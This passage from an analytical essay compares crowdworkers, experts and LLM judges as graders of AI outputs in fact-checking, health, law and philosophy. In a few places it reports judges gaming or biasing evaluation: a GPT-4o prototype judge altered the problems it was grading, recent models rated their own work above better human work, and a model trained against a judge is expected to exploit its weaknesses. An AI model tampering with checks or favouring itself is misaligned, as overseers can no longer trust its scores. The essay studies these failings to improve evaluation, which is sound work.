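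That comparison slightly overstates how well the crowd did, because 0.62 is the correlation between single fact-checkers, not averages. If the fact-checkers are equally reliable, a fourth one should correlate with the average of the first three at about 0.72. So 22 laypeople came close to matching one professional but probably fell short. The result is still impressive because the laypeople had done no research.

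The crowd did worse on articles where the professional fact-checkers disagreed. Allen and colleagues measured how often a crowd of about 26 would rate a true article above one that was not true. The crowd did so 90% to 92% of the time on articles where the fact-checkers were unanimous, and 74% to 78% of the time on the others. Some of that drop comes from the reference label, because a two-to-one verdict is less likely to be right than a unanimous one. The fact-checkers agreed less with one another on political articles (0.56) than on other subjects (0.69), but the crowd agreed with them about equally well on both.

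Later evidence also suggests that laypeople can judge news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 research articles covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference. They were more sceptical of news that went against their politics, but this didn't measurably affect how well they told true from false. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* cites experiments in which small groups of non-experts were about as accurate as experts.

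A convincing false story can push everyone's guess in the same direction, and averaging the guesses won't correct that. The standard example of a wise crowd is a group of people guessing the weight of an ox, but Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox* points out that the ox isn't trying to deceive them, as people who design false stories are. Letting people look things up may not help, since *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* reports that searching can make a false story more believable.

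Crowds probably do well at this task because laypeople and fact-checkers are answering the same factual question, and general knowledge helps. Crowds may also be good at judging some AI answers, such as a claim about how an election works. They are much less likely to be good at judging whether a reply will make a suicidal person safer, because most people have little relevant experience and may share the same wrong assumptions. If all 22 people on a panel wrongly believe that mentioning suicide is dangerous, combining their ratings won't correct the error.

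### When the public's view is what matters

For some questions, a crowd is the right group to ask even if experts disagree with it. Psychologists can say what effect an insult has, but they have no special authority over how much rudeness a public forum should tolerate. If a developer wants to know what the public finds acceptable, a gap between crowd and expert labels isn't a mistake by the crowd, but the crowd does need to resemble the public.

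Li and colleagues found that raters who had more experience of online abuse or used social media more gave the PluriHarms requests higher harm ratings on average. More educated, male and liberal raters gave lower ones. Race, income, religion and sexual orientation had no clear effect on their own.

These differences explain little of the disagreement. Demographic and psychological traits together accounted for 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits, such as politics with experience of online abuse. Features of the requests accounted for 27%. Li and colleagues note that most of the variation came from the requests, which limits how much any trait could explain. Even so, two panels with the right mix of age, sex and politics could easily differ in their ratings. Recruiting more people would help, although 100 volunteers from one platform are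 still not a representative sample of the public.

The public may also weigh harms differently from specialists. Requests involving physical danger, crime or harm to children drew higher ratings, while psychological harm was associated with lower ratings after accounting for other features. Li and colleagues had no clinicians rate the same requests, so it is unclear whether professionals would rate them similarly. But a developer of a mental-health chatbot should check this before using crowd labels to decide which replies are harmful.

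Judging some requests takes both public values and expert knowledge. For example, raters were divided over a request for the objects that the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm. The public can reasonably have a say in how freely a chatbot should discuss self-harm, but people who study it should judge whether a list of objects would endanger a vulnerable reader. A single harm score from either group combines these two judgments.

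A crowd label is also evidence of public opinion only if a person chose it. If workers paste the items into a chatbot and copy its answers, the developer is paying for a model's opinion, and an LLM judge that agrees with those labels may just be agreeing with another model. Repeated items might not expose this, because a chatbot can give the same answer twice. The SummEval ratings date from 2020, before ChatGPT, so chatbot use can't explain that gap, but it is a reason to check how workers produced more recent crowd labels.

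## LLM judges compared with professionals in medicine, law and science

Crowdworkers and LLM judges are both cheap substitutes for experts. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) compared both with experts in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. They wrote 25 prompts about diet and 25 about mental health, and collected one answer to each from GPT-4o and one from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ten dietitians picked the better answer in each diet pair, and ten clinical psychologists did the same for mental health. Ten crowdworkers per field and GPT-4, the LLM judge, also chose between the same answers.

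| Percent agreement | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 told to act as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and crowdworkers | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 told to act as an expert, and crowdworkers | 76% | 76% |

Random guessing would give 50%. The 68% and 64% in the study's abstract come from the prompt that told GPT-4 to act as an expert, but that instruction probably made little difference. All the GPT-4 figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests that each of the 25 questions counted once. If so, the four-point gain with that prompt was one question in each field. GPT-4 also matched the crowd on only four or five more questions per field than it matched the experts. That difference could easily be due to chance, although Szymanski and colleagues report that it is highly significant.

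In a written explanation, one psychologist called an answer "Like harmful, bad" because it told someone what condition they probably had based on a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often missed problems like this. It also tended to rate detailed answers as clearer, while the experts wanted short answers that a worried client could take in. Like the experts, it favored answers that referred people to a professional.

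### What later health studies found

Many later studies report higher agreement, but often on narrower tasks. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies published between January 2023 and February 2026 and summarised how well LLM judges matched human experts on three common measures.

| Measure | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 13 | 66% | 83% | 96% |
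| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Correlation | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The task explains much of the spread. The 96% came from a panel of four models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, that scored multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines, with 500 samples for validation. Another study reached 89% when it checked 13,290 separate statements in hospital summaries for accuracy. Agreement on a mental-health counselling rubric was 73%. The 66% came from GPT-5.2, a fairly recent model, which had to decide whether a biomedical term was a correct, broader, narrower or unrelated match. (Agreement is harder to reach with four labels than with two.)

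Some of the high figures also cover only part of what was tested. DeepSeek-R1's correlation of 0.94 is for one of five dimensions in a psychosocial safety rubric. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts, but only 0.24 on versions the researchers had altered.

An LLM judge's measured agreement with experts can depend as much on the choice of reference label as on the judge. In one reviewed study, a judge matched at least one expert 83% of the time but matched the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Matching at least one expert is very easy, even by guessing. If three experts answer yes or no and split on 40% of items, a coin flip matches at least one expert on every split item and on half of the others, or 70% overall. It matches the majority only 50% of the time.

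### HealthBench's grader and the physicians

HealthBench allows a much larger comparison, because physicians and OpenAI's grader have marked many of the same replies against the same criteria. Researchers measure their agreement using macro F1. For each label ("met" and "not met"), F1 combines the share of the grader's labels that match the physicians' with the share of the physicians' labels that the grader also gave. Macro F1 averages the two labels' F1 scores, so the more common label doesn't dominate.

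On HealthBench, LLM graders seem to agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that the original grader, GPT-4.1, had a macro F1 of 0.709 in 2025. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the conversation's theme. In May 2026, *MeditronFO* (2026) tested Gemma-4-31B on 29,511 judgments from 3,671 conversations, each labelled by two to five physicians. Gemma scored 0.698 and the physicians 0.672. But on 52 cases that *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, shares with this set, graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 and the physicians 0.728.

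That level of agreement isn't very high. On the Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians gave the same label to 75.6% of 911 items (kappa 0.51). *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* argues that GPT-4.1's score mainly reflects disagreement among the physicians, who split on about 22.5% of cases, rather than a weakness in the grader.

This is probably only partly right. Suppose two physicians label every item, disagree on 22.5% of the items, and have a macro F1 of 0.67 with each other. A judge that gave the right label whenever they agreed, and sided with one of them at random whenever they disagreed, would have a macro F1 of about 0.84. GPT-4.1 and Gemma scored well below that, so they probably made a fair number of mistakes on items where the physicians agreed.

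Two graders that agree with physicians equally well can also produce different scores. *MeditronFO* used Gemma to grade OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and compared the results with OpenAI's published scores, which were graded by GPT-4.1. On criteria that several physicians had endorsed, the score from Gemma was 6.4 points lower. On the full test, Gemma gave gpt-oss-120b a higher score at low reasoning effort than OpenAI had reported at high effort, so Gemma was apparently stricter on some criteria and more lenient on others. A developer who changed graders between releases could mistake the difference in scores for a change in the chatbot.

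### Ranking chatbots and scoring replies

An LLM judge can rank mental health chatbots well but score individual replies poorly. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 counselling conversations, each with nine AI replies and one human reply. Experts with psychiatric training scored every reply from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, as did four LLM judges: GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers averaged the scores given to each model's replies, then calculated intraclass correlations (ICCs) between each judge and the experts. The ICCs below ignore constant differences in harshness.

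| Criterion | ICC across the four judges | Judge's average minus experts' | Experts' averages for the nine AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | +0.25 to +0.77 | 3.07 to 4.51 |
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 | 3.32 to 4.76 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | +0.58 to +0.82 | 3.62 to 4.60 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73 to 0.90 | +0.43 to +0.75 | 3.20 to 4.72 |
| Understanding | 0.36 to 0.87 | +0.03 to +0.40 | 4.07 to 4.89 |
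| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | +0.05 to +0.43 | 4.08 to 4.89 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | +0.12 to +0.25 | 4.46 to 4.96 |

Badawi and colleagues suggest that rating safety and relevance may require expertise that the judges lack. Another possible explanation is that the experts gave nearly all the models high scores for safety, relevance and understanding (last column), and the ICC tends to fall when the items barely differ. To find out whether judges can recognise unsafe replies, researchers would need more replies that the experts consider unsafe.

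The high ICCs are also weak evidence of how accurately the judges score single replies. On guidance, where the judges ranked the models very well, their typical error on one reply was about one point on the five-point scale. Some of that error may come from the experts, who gave 70 scores per conversation in 5 to 10 minutes, or one every four to nine seconds including reading time.

The psychosis study mentioned earlier, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, had three LLM judges assess 64 single replies to simulated users with psychosis on seven yes-or-no criteria, so each judge gave 448 verdicts. Kappa with the human consensus was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi K2, compared with 0.80 between the two human raters. On single criteria, kappa ranged from 0.34 for Kimi to 1.00 for Gemini, which agreed perfectly with the human consensus on whether a reply failed to suggest professional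 help.

However, neither human rater had clinical training. The study therefore compares LLM judges with two careful non-specialists at applying criteria that clinicians helped to write. Clinicians might not always accept the verdicts. For example, one criterion counts questioning a delusion as a fault, although the paper cites clinical guidelines that encourage patients to re-evaluate their beliefs. VERA-MH is better evidence about professional judgement because it compared GPT-4o with clinicians, and GPT-4o agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

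### Sixteen law professors

In law, *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) studied short answers to students' questions about contracts. Sixteen professors from 14 US law schools, who all taught from the same casebook, submitted questions that students typically ask in office hours. The researchers chose 40, ten in each of four categories: cases and statutes, legal doctrine, hypothetical cases, and policy.

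Each professor then answered ten questions that colleagues had written, taking about three minutes per question and avoiding research where possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that could consult the casebook, answered all 40 questions. The researchers told both to keep to the length of a typical professor's answer.

The professors made 2,918 blind comparisons, each time choosing the answer they would rather give a student, with no ties allowed. When comparing an AI answer with a professor's, they chose the AI answer about 75% of the time. On average, they flagged 3.5% of AI answers and 12.1% of professors' answers as harmful to learning.

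Salinas and colleagues measured how often two professors agreed when comparing the same Gemini answer with the same human answer. Agreement was about 77% on policy, 68% on cases and statutes, and 65% on both doctrine and hypothetical cases. They see this as evidence of a shared professional standard, because agreement was above the lowest level possible given Gemini's win rate.

That test is weak because observed agreement can never fall below the minimum, and can exceed it even when professors are evenly divided. If two of four professors choose Gemini and two choose the human answer, two of the six possible pairs agree, so observed agreement is 33%, while the formula for the minimum gives 0%. The test therefore counts an even split as evidence that the professors share a standard.

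A better baseline would be the agreement expected from people who vote independently. If everyone chose Gemini 76% of the time regardless of the answers' content, two people would agree on 0.76² + 0.24², or about 63%, of comparisons. The professors' agreement was barely above that on doctrine and hypothetical cases, and clearly above it only on policy. They agreed most on policy, which is surprising because those questions are the most open-ended, and ten questions are too few to be confident that this would happen again. However, Salinas and colleagues report that a separate analysis, based on correlations between the professors, also supports a shared standard.

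### Whether Llama can stand in for the professors

Because the professors had time to compare only two AI systems, Salinas and colleagues used Llama-4 Maverick to judge the others. They first checked it on 754 pairs of answers, with just under four professors' votes per pair on average:

1. Remove one professor's vote from every pair that the professor judged.
2. Find the majority among the remaining votes, and drop pairs with a tie or no votes left (about 14%).
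3. Count how often the absent professor and Maverick each match that majority.
4. Repeat for all 16 professors.

Maverick matched the majority about as often as the best-matching professor did, and more often than most of the others.

But a judge could do well on this test without knowing any contract law. Suppose again that each professor independently chooses the AI answer 76% of the time. A majority of three professors would then choose the AI answer about 85% of the time. A judge that always chose the AI answer would match the majority that often, while a typical professor would match it only about 68% of the time. Real votes aren't independent, and this strategy wouldn't work on those of the 754 pairs that contained two AI answers. Separate results for those pairs would show whether Maverick was doing more than recognising AI answers.

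Maverick then judged 42,652 pairs and ranked every AI system above the professors, with Claude Opus 4.7 first. Ranking the AI systems above the professors is consistent with the professors' own votes. The order among the AI systems is less certain, because Maverick was mostly comparing models the professors had never seen.

Even a judge that always matched the majority of professors would show only which answer they prefer. An answer can misstate a rule and still win because it is fuller or better organised. The researchers expected each comparison to take about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to check a point of law. The harm flags come closer to testing whether an answer is legally sound, but flagging was optional, and the researchers validated Maverick only on preferences.

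Lawyers could test soundness by checking each answer against the relevant cases and statutes. Researchers could then see which answer Maverick chose when the more popular one contained an error. On questions without a settled answer, the lawyers could check whether each answer stated the law correctly and covered the main arguments. The study included few such questions. The professors who wrote its 40 questions labelled 24 as having a clear answer, seven as depending on a vague standard and three as lacking a clear rule or precedent.

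### Science and professional work

Scientific questions often have correct answers that a judge can use as a reference, but in the physics benchmarks discussed earlier, faulty questions and reference answers caused many of the models' apparent failures. Judges have more trouble when they must interpret specialist material themselves. Li and colleagues' health review describes judges that confused long-standing diagnoses with new ones when grading medical coding, which made the tested systems look better than they were. Another judge, a prototype based on GPT-4o, changed the matching problems it was supposed to grade.

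OpenAI's GDPval (2025) covers professional tasks from 44 occupations. Its automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. This five-point gap is smaller than the 11- or 12-point gap Szymanski and colleagues found for GPT-4 without the expert prompt, but the tasks and methods differ too much to conclude that LLM judges have improved.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI graded models by hand on tasks from its own work. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two were almost level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. This result is a reason to have professionals check a sample of the work directly, but it doesn't show that an LLM judge would have missed the difference.

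### Order, length, leniency and self-preference

Some LLM judges favour an answer because of its position in a pair, as Qwen 3 8B did in Norman and colleagues' 2026 tests. Researchers can detect this by showing each pair in both orders and accepting a verdict only if it stays the same. Only 8 of the 134 health studies that Li and colleagues reviewed used calibration methods such as swapping the order. However, studies that score answers one at a time don't have this problem.

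Length is more complicated because it also affects experts' choices. It was the strongest predictor of which answer the law professors preferred. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, one that was a standard deviation longer, on a logarithmic scale, would win about 65% of the time. The AI answers won more often than their length and style predicted, so length doesn't fully explain their success. But when experts tend to choose longer answers, an LLM judge that simply favors longer answers will agree with them fairly often. Researchers could test for this with pairs in which the shorter answer is better. Such pairs would also show whether newer judges still score detail as clarity, as GPT-4 did in 2024.

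Leniency matters most when a developer uses a fixed pass mark. In Badawi and colleagues' study, GPT-4o scored replies 4.78 for empathy on average, while experts scored the same replies 3.96. If the developer required an average of 4.5, the replies would pass under GPT-4o's scores but not under the experts'. Subtracting a constant from the judge's scores would help, but each criterion would need a different one. GPT-4o scored 0.82 points above the experts on empathy and 0.22 above them on safety, while o4-mini was slightly harsher than the experts on informativeness. Instructions can also change how strict a judge is. Li and colleagues describe a medical-education judge that graded leniently until researchers told it to be stricter.

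Judges may also favour their own output. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that recent models rated their own work above better work by humans. Even without this bias, a judge can overrate a model from the same family. If both lack the same piece of medical knowledge, the judge will miss the chatbot's mistake. Badawi and colleagues excluded judges' ratings of their own model family, and *JHealthBench-L* reports a second grader's ranking when the main grader and the model come from the same developer. These precautions reduce favouritism, but models from different developers may still share some knowledge gaps.

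### When judges disagree about safety

Whether a chatbot looks safe can depend on which judge rates it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues gave six judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B, the same English-language chatbot replies. One set of 300 replies covered automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, and another set of 56 covered violence, crime and similar harms. The table shows how much the judges agreed with one another.

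| Criterion | Regulated advice: alpha | Regulated advice: raw agreement | Violence and crime: alpha | Violence and crime: raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | −0.04 | 74% | 0.60 | 92% |
| Helpful | 0.19 | 90% | 0.78 | 90% |
| Refuses the request | 0.40 | 100% | 0.90 | 95% |
| Gives enough warnings | 0.13 | 82% | 0.52 | 81% |
| Explains its decision | 0.54 | 77% | 0.52 | 77% |
| Culturally sensitive | 0.19 | 85% | 0.03 | 54% |

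Some of the low alphas are partly due to rare labels, such as refusals in the set on regulated advice. The disagreement about safety was more substantial. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the replies about regulated advice unsafe on the grounds that an LLM should not give such advice, while the other judges mostly labeled them safe. This resembles the psychiatrists' disagreement about what a chatbot should do.

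The study has no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right. A developer could resolve the disagreement by deciding whether its chatbot may give this kind of advice and writing that decision into the rubric. Otherwise, the developer sets the policy unintentionally when it chooses Haiku or Gemini as the judge.

### Which criteria judges match, and whether newer models do better

LLM judges match people best when a criterion names something specific to look for. That can be an omission, as when Gemini matched people perfectly on missing referrals, but broader questions about what is missing are harder. Vishnubhotla and colleagues checked some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts by hand and found that it often failed to flag missing warnings, even though the prompt included a question about them. In one case it marked an English reply safe and its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings,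 although neither had any.

LLM judges also have weak areas outside emotional topics. Li and colleagues report that judges of clinical summaries were bad at assessing repetition, coherence, invented facts and grammar, and sometimes matched experts less well than a simple text-similarity measure did. Conversely, the judges in Badawi and colleagues' study did well at ranking models on empathy, but scored them too generously. A developer could reasonably use such a judge to choose the more empathetic of two chatbots, but its score wouldn't be good evidence that either is empathetic enough.

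Evidence that newer judges match experts better is mixed. GPT-5.2 did no better than the older GPT-4o on VERA-MH. Gemma-4-31B scored about the same on HealthBench in 2026 as GPT-4.1 had in 2025, though Gemma is a fairly small model. Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better in 2026 than GPT-4 had in 2023 on the human votes from MT-Bench, which cover general chat, but disagreement among the voters left little room for improvement.

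Newer models have improved much more at answering questions with verifiable answers, and GPT-6 Astra even exposed errors in specialists' physics solutions. It is less clear how much of that ability carries over to grading advice about diet or mental health. Researchers could test this by giving Szymanski and colleagues' questions and answers to current LLM judges and comparing the verdicts with the experts' existing ones. But the study has only 25 questions per field, and researchers would need many more to detect a small or moderate improvement.

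## LLM judges on philosophy, ethics and politics

Dietitians and law professors can check at least part of an answer against studies or statutes, but nobody can check that way whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call such questions "conceptual", meaning that they are contested but people can still make progress on them by debating. To test LLM judges on these questions, they had experts grade arguments instead of conclusions.

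The approach assumes that people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree about whether an objection is good. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism and Bob replies that the theory has problems when the amount of happiness is infinite. Utilitarians and their opponents could both call this a sensible objection. They could also agree that, if Alice limited her claim to finite cases, the objection hardly matters.

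The dataset, now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), pairs short position texts with critiques of them. Topics include AI safety, decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind and politics. The September 2025 version had 951 critiques of 442 positions, with 1,458 expert ratings. LLMs wrote about half of those critiques. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes the August 2026 release, which has 1,461 critiques of 560 positions and 2,140 ratings.

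### Seven ratings for one critique

Experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales.

| Rating | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
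| Dead weight | How much of the text adds nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether the critique sticks to one point |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

Multiplying centrality by strength gives the share of the position that the critique refutes. A product of 0.25 means someone who had found the position convincing should now be a quarter less confident in it. The expert starts with this product and adjusts it for insight, clarity and mistakes to get the overall rating. An appeal to authority has no strength, so "most philosophers reject dualism" scores zero as a critique of dualism.

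Cooper and colleagues compare raters only on the product of centrality and strength, because people often split the same overall judgment differently between the two. If a critique shows that a voting system breaks an unimportant rule, one expert may rate the critique as central but weak, while another may rate it as strong but peripheral.

The 2025 paper scores judges in two ways. The ranking error looks at pairs of critiques of the same position. A judge that puts a pair in the expert's order loses nothing, and a judge that reverses it loses the gap between the expert's two overall scores. Reversing a 0.45 and a 0.43 therefore costs only 0.02. The other measure adds up the gaps between the judge's ratings and the expert's:

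loss = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

Each term is the absolute gap on that rating. If the expert rated clarity below 0.5, only the clarity and overall gaps count, because the other ratings mean little when a critique is unintelligible.

### Aunt Dahlia and the is/ought gap

Many philosophers hold that purely factual premises can't establish a moral conclusion. One position in the dataset is that the following argument is a counterexample, because both its premises are factual: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

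One critique is that the premise about Bertie already contains an "ought". The word appears only in a description of what Aunt Dahlia believes, so someone who thinks nobody has any moral obligations could accept the premise. Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9, on the grounds that the belief covertly introduces moral content.

A better critique is that the other premise implies a moral claim. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The experts gave this critique scores of 0.95, 1 and 1.

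Opus 4 rated the critique 0.9 higher than Emery Cooper, the dataset's main rater, on overall and on strength, and 1.0 higher on correctness. It matched her ratings on everything else. Its loss was 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.0, or 0.73, about three times its average loss of 0.242. The ranking error might not have reflected this mistake at all. If Opus had rated the better critique 0.95, it would have put the two in the right order, and its ranking error would have been zero.

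GPT-5 had the lowest ranking error in September 2025, at 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random scores. Random scores should reverse half of the pairs, so GPT-5 got roughly 23% wrong, with large-gap pairs counting more. Extra reasoning before the verdict made little difference. Cooper and colleagues suspect that AI companies train this reasoning mostly on maths and code, and that it doesn't carry over to this task. They also report that, on squared error, only a few frontier models beat a judge that gave every critique the dataset's average overall score.

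### Eight hours of discussion

To find out how much experts agree, Cooper and colleagues selected 52 critiques at random. Four people rated all of them, a fifth rated 43 and a sixth rated 23, without seeing one another's scores. They then spent seven to eight hours discussing and revising their ratings in two meetings, and some more time doing so in writing. The instructions were to change a rating only because of a point about the argument, not because others disagreed.

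The table shows how far each set of ratings was from the experts' average after the discussion, using the loss above.

| Ratings | Distance from the final average |
|---|---|
| Experts, before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Experts, after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

GPT-5's ratings were further from the average of the experts' final scores than any expert's initial ratings were. This comparison favours the experts, because the average includes their own final scores and GPT-5 had no chance to argue for its ratings. But GPT-5 also did worse than Caspar Oesterheld when both were compared with Cooper's first ratings. On 209 critiques that Oesterheld also rated, his loss was 0.139 and GPT-5's was 0.208.

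Most large disagreements between raters came from different readings of a text, and discussion resolved nearly all of them. The raters even agreed closely on the strength of one critique despite holding opposite views about its conclusion. This is good evidence for grading arguments instead of conclusions, but the raters work together, and the four who rated every critique also wrote the paper. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results.

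Three large disagreements remained. One was over a critique of the position that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by moving households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live, and its overall scores were 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. The experts couldn't agree on how far the position had already taken this loss of choice into account, so the quality of an argument can itself be contested on political questions.

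### Scores in 2026

The 2026 version of LMCA uses a simpler score, which Epoch AI defines as the Pearson correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. A correlation doesn't change when a judge rates everything too high by the same amount, so the score doesn't show this kind of leniency.

Cooper and colleagues estimate from the experts' agreement with one another that a perfect judge would score about 85. Under the ceiling formula given earlier, this implies a reliability of about 0.72 for the expert ratings. That is much higher than the reliability of the three psychiatrists' average on boundaries, but high reliability is easier to reach with the LMCA critiques because they range from worthless to devastating.

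LMCA also makes up 60% of a composite score, the Conceptual Reasoning Index. ACCoRD and DTBench make up 20% each. ACCoRD checks whether a model's answers are consistent (for example, a model should never rate "A and B" as more probable than A), and DTBench is a set of multiple-choice questions about decision theory. Neither ACCoRD nor DTBench measures how well a model judges arguments, so a model can raise its index score without becoming a better judge.

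Claude Opus 5 had the highest index in August 2026, at 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of 91. The index combines LMCA with two other benchmarks. Even if Opus 5 had perfect marks on those two, it must have scored at least 56 on LMCA. Cooper and colleagues report that the best LMCA scores were still well below 85. They loosely expect models to start approaching the ceiling around August 2027.

### One main rater, with help from LLM judges

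Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques. Everyone else contributed about 695 ratings in total, so more than half of the critiques must have only Cooper's rating. LMCA therefore largely measures how closely a judge matches one researcher. Rating even a short critique takes 5 to 15 minutes, which helps explain why so few people did it.

This also affects the ceiling, which assumes that nobody can predict the noise in the ratings. If Cooper is consistently harsher than her colleagues on arguments that appeal to intuition, a judge could learn that habit and score above 85 without being better at philosophy. In another of the three unresolved disagreements, the critique argued that a person born without legs is as unfree to walk as a person whose government removed them. Cooper gave it 0.35 overall, while the other three gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. This gap may reflect such a habit,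 but one critique can't establish it. Researchers could check by comparing Cooper's ratings with her colleagues' on each type of argument.

Cooper also compared her ratings with those of the strongest LLM judges and rechecked the largest disagreements. This catches some of her mistakes, but only where the judges disagree with her. If she misreads ten critiques and the judges make the same mistake on four of them, she may correct the other six, but the four shared mistakes stay in the reference labels and make the judges look more accurate than they are. Seeing a judge's reasoning could also draw her towards its rating on close calls.

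The size of this effect is unclear. On the 52 test critiques, Cooper's average distance from the final consensus fell from 0.123 to 0.077 when she double-checked her ratings before the discussion, with the judges' verdicts available. She felt that taking a second look had helped much more than seeing the verdicts. Rechecking a random sample without the verdicts would test that impression. The dataset also keeps every original rating, so researchers could score the judges against those.

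Cooper and colleagues also used judges to choose critiques. They generated many with LLMs and added those the best judges disagreed on, which makes the test harder for those judges. But a judge could do well by recognising the style, because weak critiques tend to come from models, while the long ones the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong.

### Training a judge on the ratings

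These results come from generic judges that had not been adapted to the experts. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports on training Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model, on the LMCA ratings. The judge reads a critique and rates it with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing out any reasoning. The researchers average the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. Training moves that probability towards the expert's rating and penalises near misses less than large ones.

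The researchers trained the judge five times, holding back a different set of critiques each time. On average, training closed about half the gap in ranking error between the original Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8, and the trained judge often did as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the improvement came from scoring bad critiques more accurately. In one held-out set, among critiques the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, the original Qwen gave a score of 0.9 or higher to 29% of those written by models and 10% of those written by humans. The trained judge scored none of them that high.

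The 29% figure probably exaggerates how easily Qwen gives fluent nonsense high scores, because the dataset's builders deliberately included some critiques that LLM judges overrated. But a judge that rewards empty arguments would be a bad source of training grades, so learning to reject them is useful.

The researchers reworded the critiques to test whether training had only taught the judge to distrust a model's writing style. The trained judge kept its advantage, which rules out memorised wording as the explanation, but not cues that survive a rewrite, such as the type of objection. On Mandarin translations, the trained judge did worse than the original judge in two of the five runs. Longer training may fix that. In the one run the researchers extended from three passes through the data to twelve, the error fell from 0.076 to 0.053 in English and from 0.084 to 0.055 in Mandarin.

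These results show that a few hundred expert ratings can make a judge agree more with those experts. But Cooper supplied most of the ratings, so the judge may have learned Cooper's tastes as well as what makes an argument good. Comparing its ratings with those of philosophers outside the project would help separate the two. The researchers also expect that a model trained to score well with this judge would learn to exploit its weaknesses.

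### Neutral in conversation, partisan as a judge

A chatbot that gives a balanced answer to a contested question is not necessarily a balanced judge. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected about 900 questions with two defensible answers. The questions ranged from moral dilemmas and political controversies to whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Where the source had human answers, the researchers mostly kept questions on which no more than 70% of people chose the same answer.

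The study tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a model answered a question directly, it could agree, disagree or call the matter debatable. When it acted as a judge, it read two short texts by another copy of the same model, one arguing for each side. It either picked the better text, with ties allowed, or scored each one separately from 0 to 10. The models were fairly neutral when answering but much more likely to favour one side when judging.

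A judge can favour a text without taking its side, though, because the prompt asked about qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and one text may have been better written. When the researchers replaced the texts with a bare "yes" and "no", GPT-4o became extremely neutral. Radharapu and colleagues also found that judges responded to the quality of reasoning and presentation, which is what they are asked to assess in LMCA. Separate scores also make ties unlikely, because a judge with no view on the question could easily give one text a 7 and the other an 8.

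The result still matters for training, because a chatbot that learns from a judge's scores will drift towards whichever side the judge consistently scores higher, whether the scores reflect the position itself or how the case for it is written. To find out which, researchers could write several texts of different quality for each side. A judge that responds only to quality should score a good text above a poor one, whichever side each supports.

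The balanced answers also depended partly on the format. Without an explicit neutral option, GPT-4o often chose a side when answering, too. A rubric for contested questions should therefore at least let the judge declare a tie.

### Reading the philosophy of Supreme Court justices

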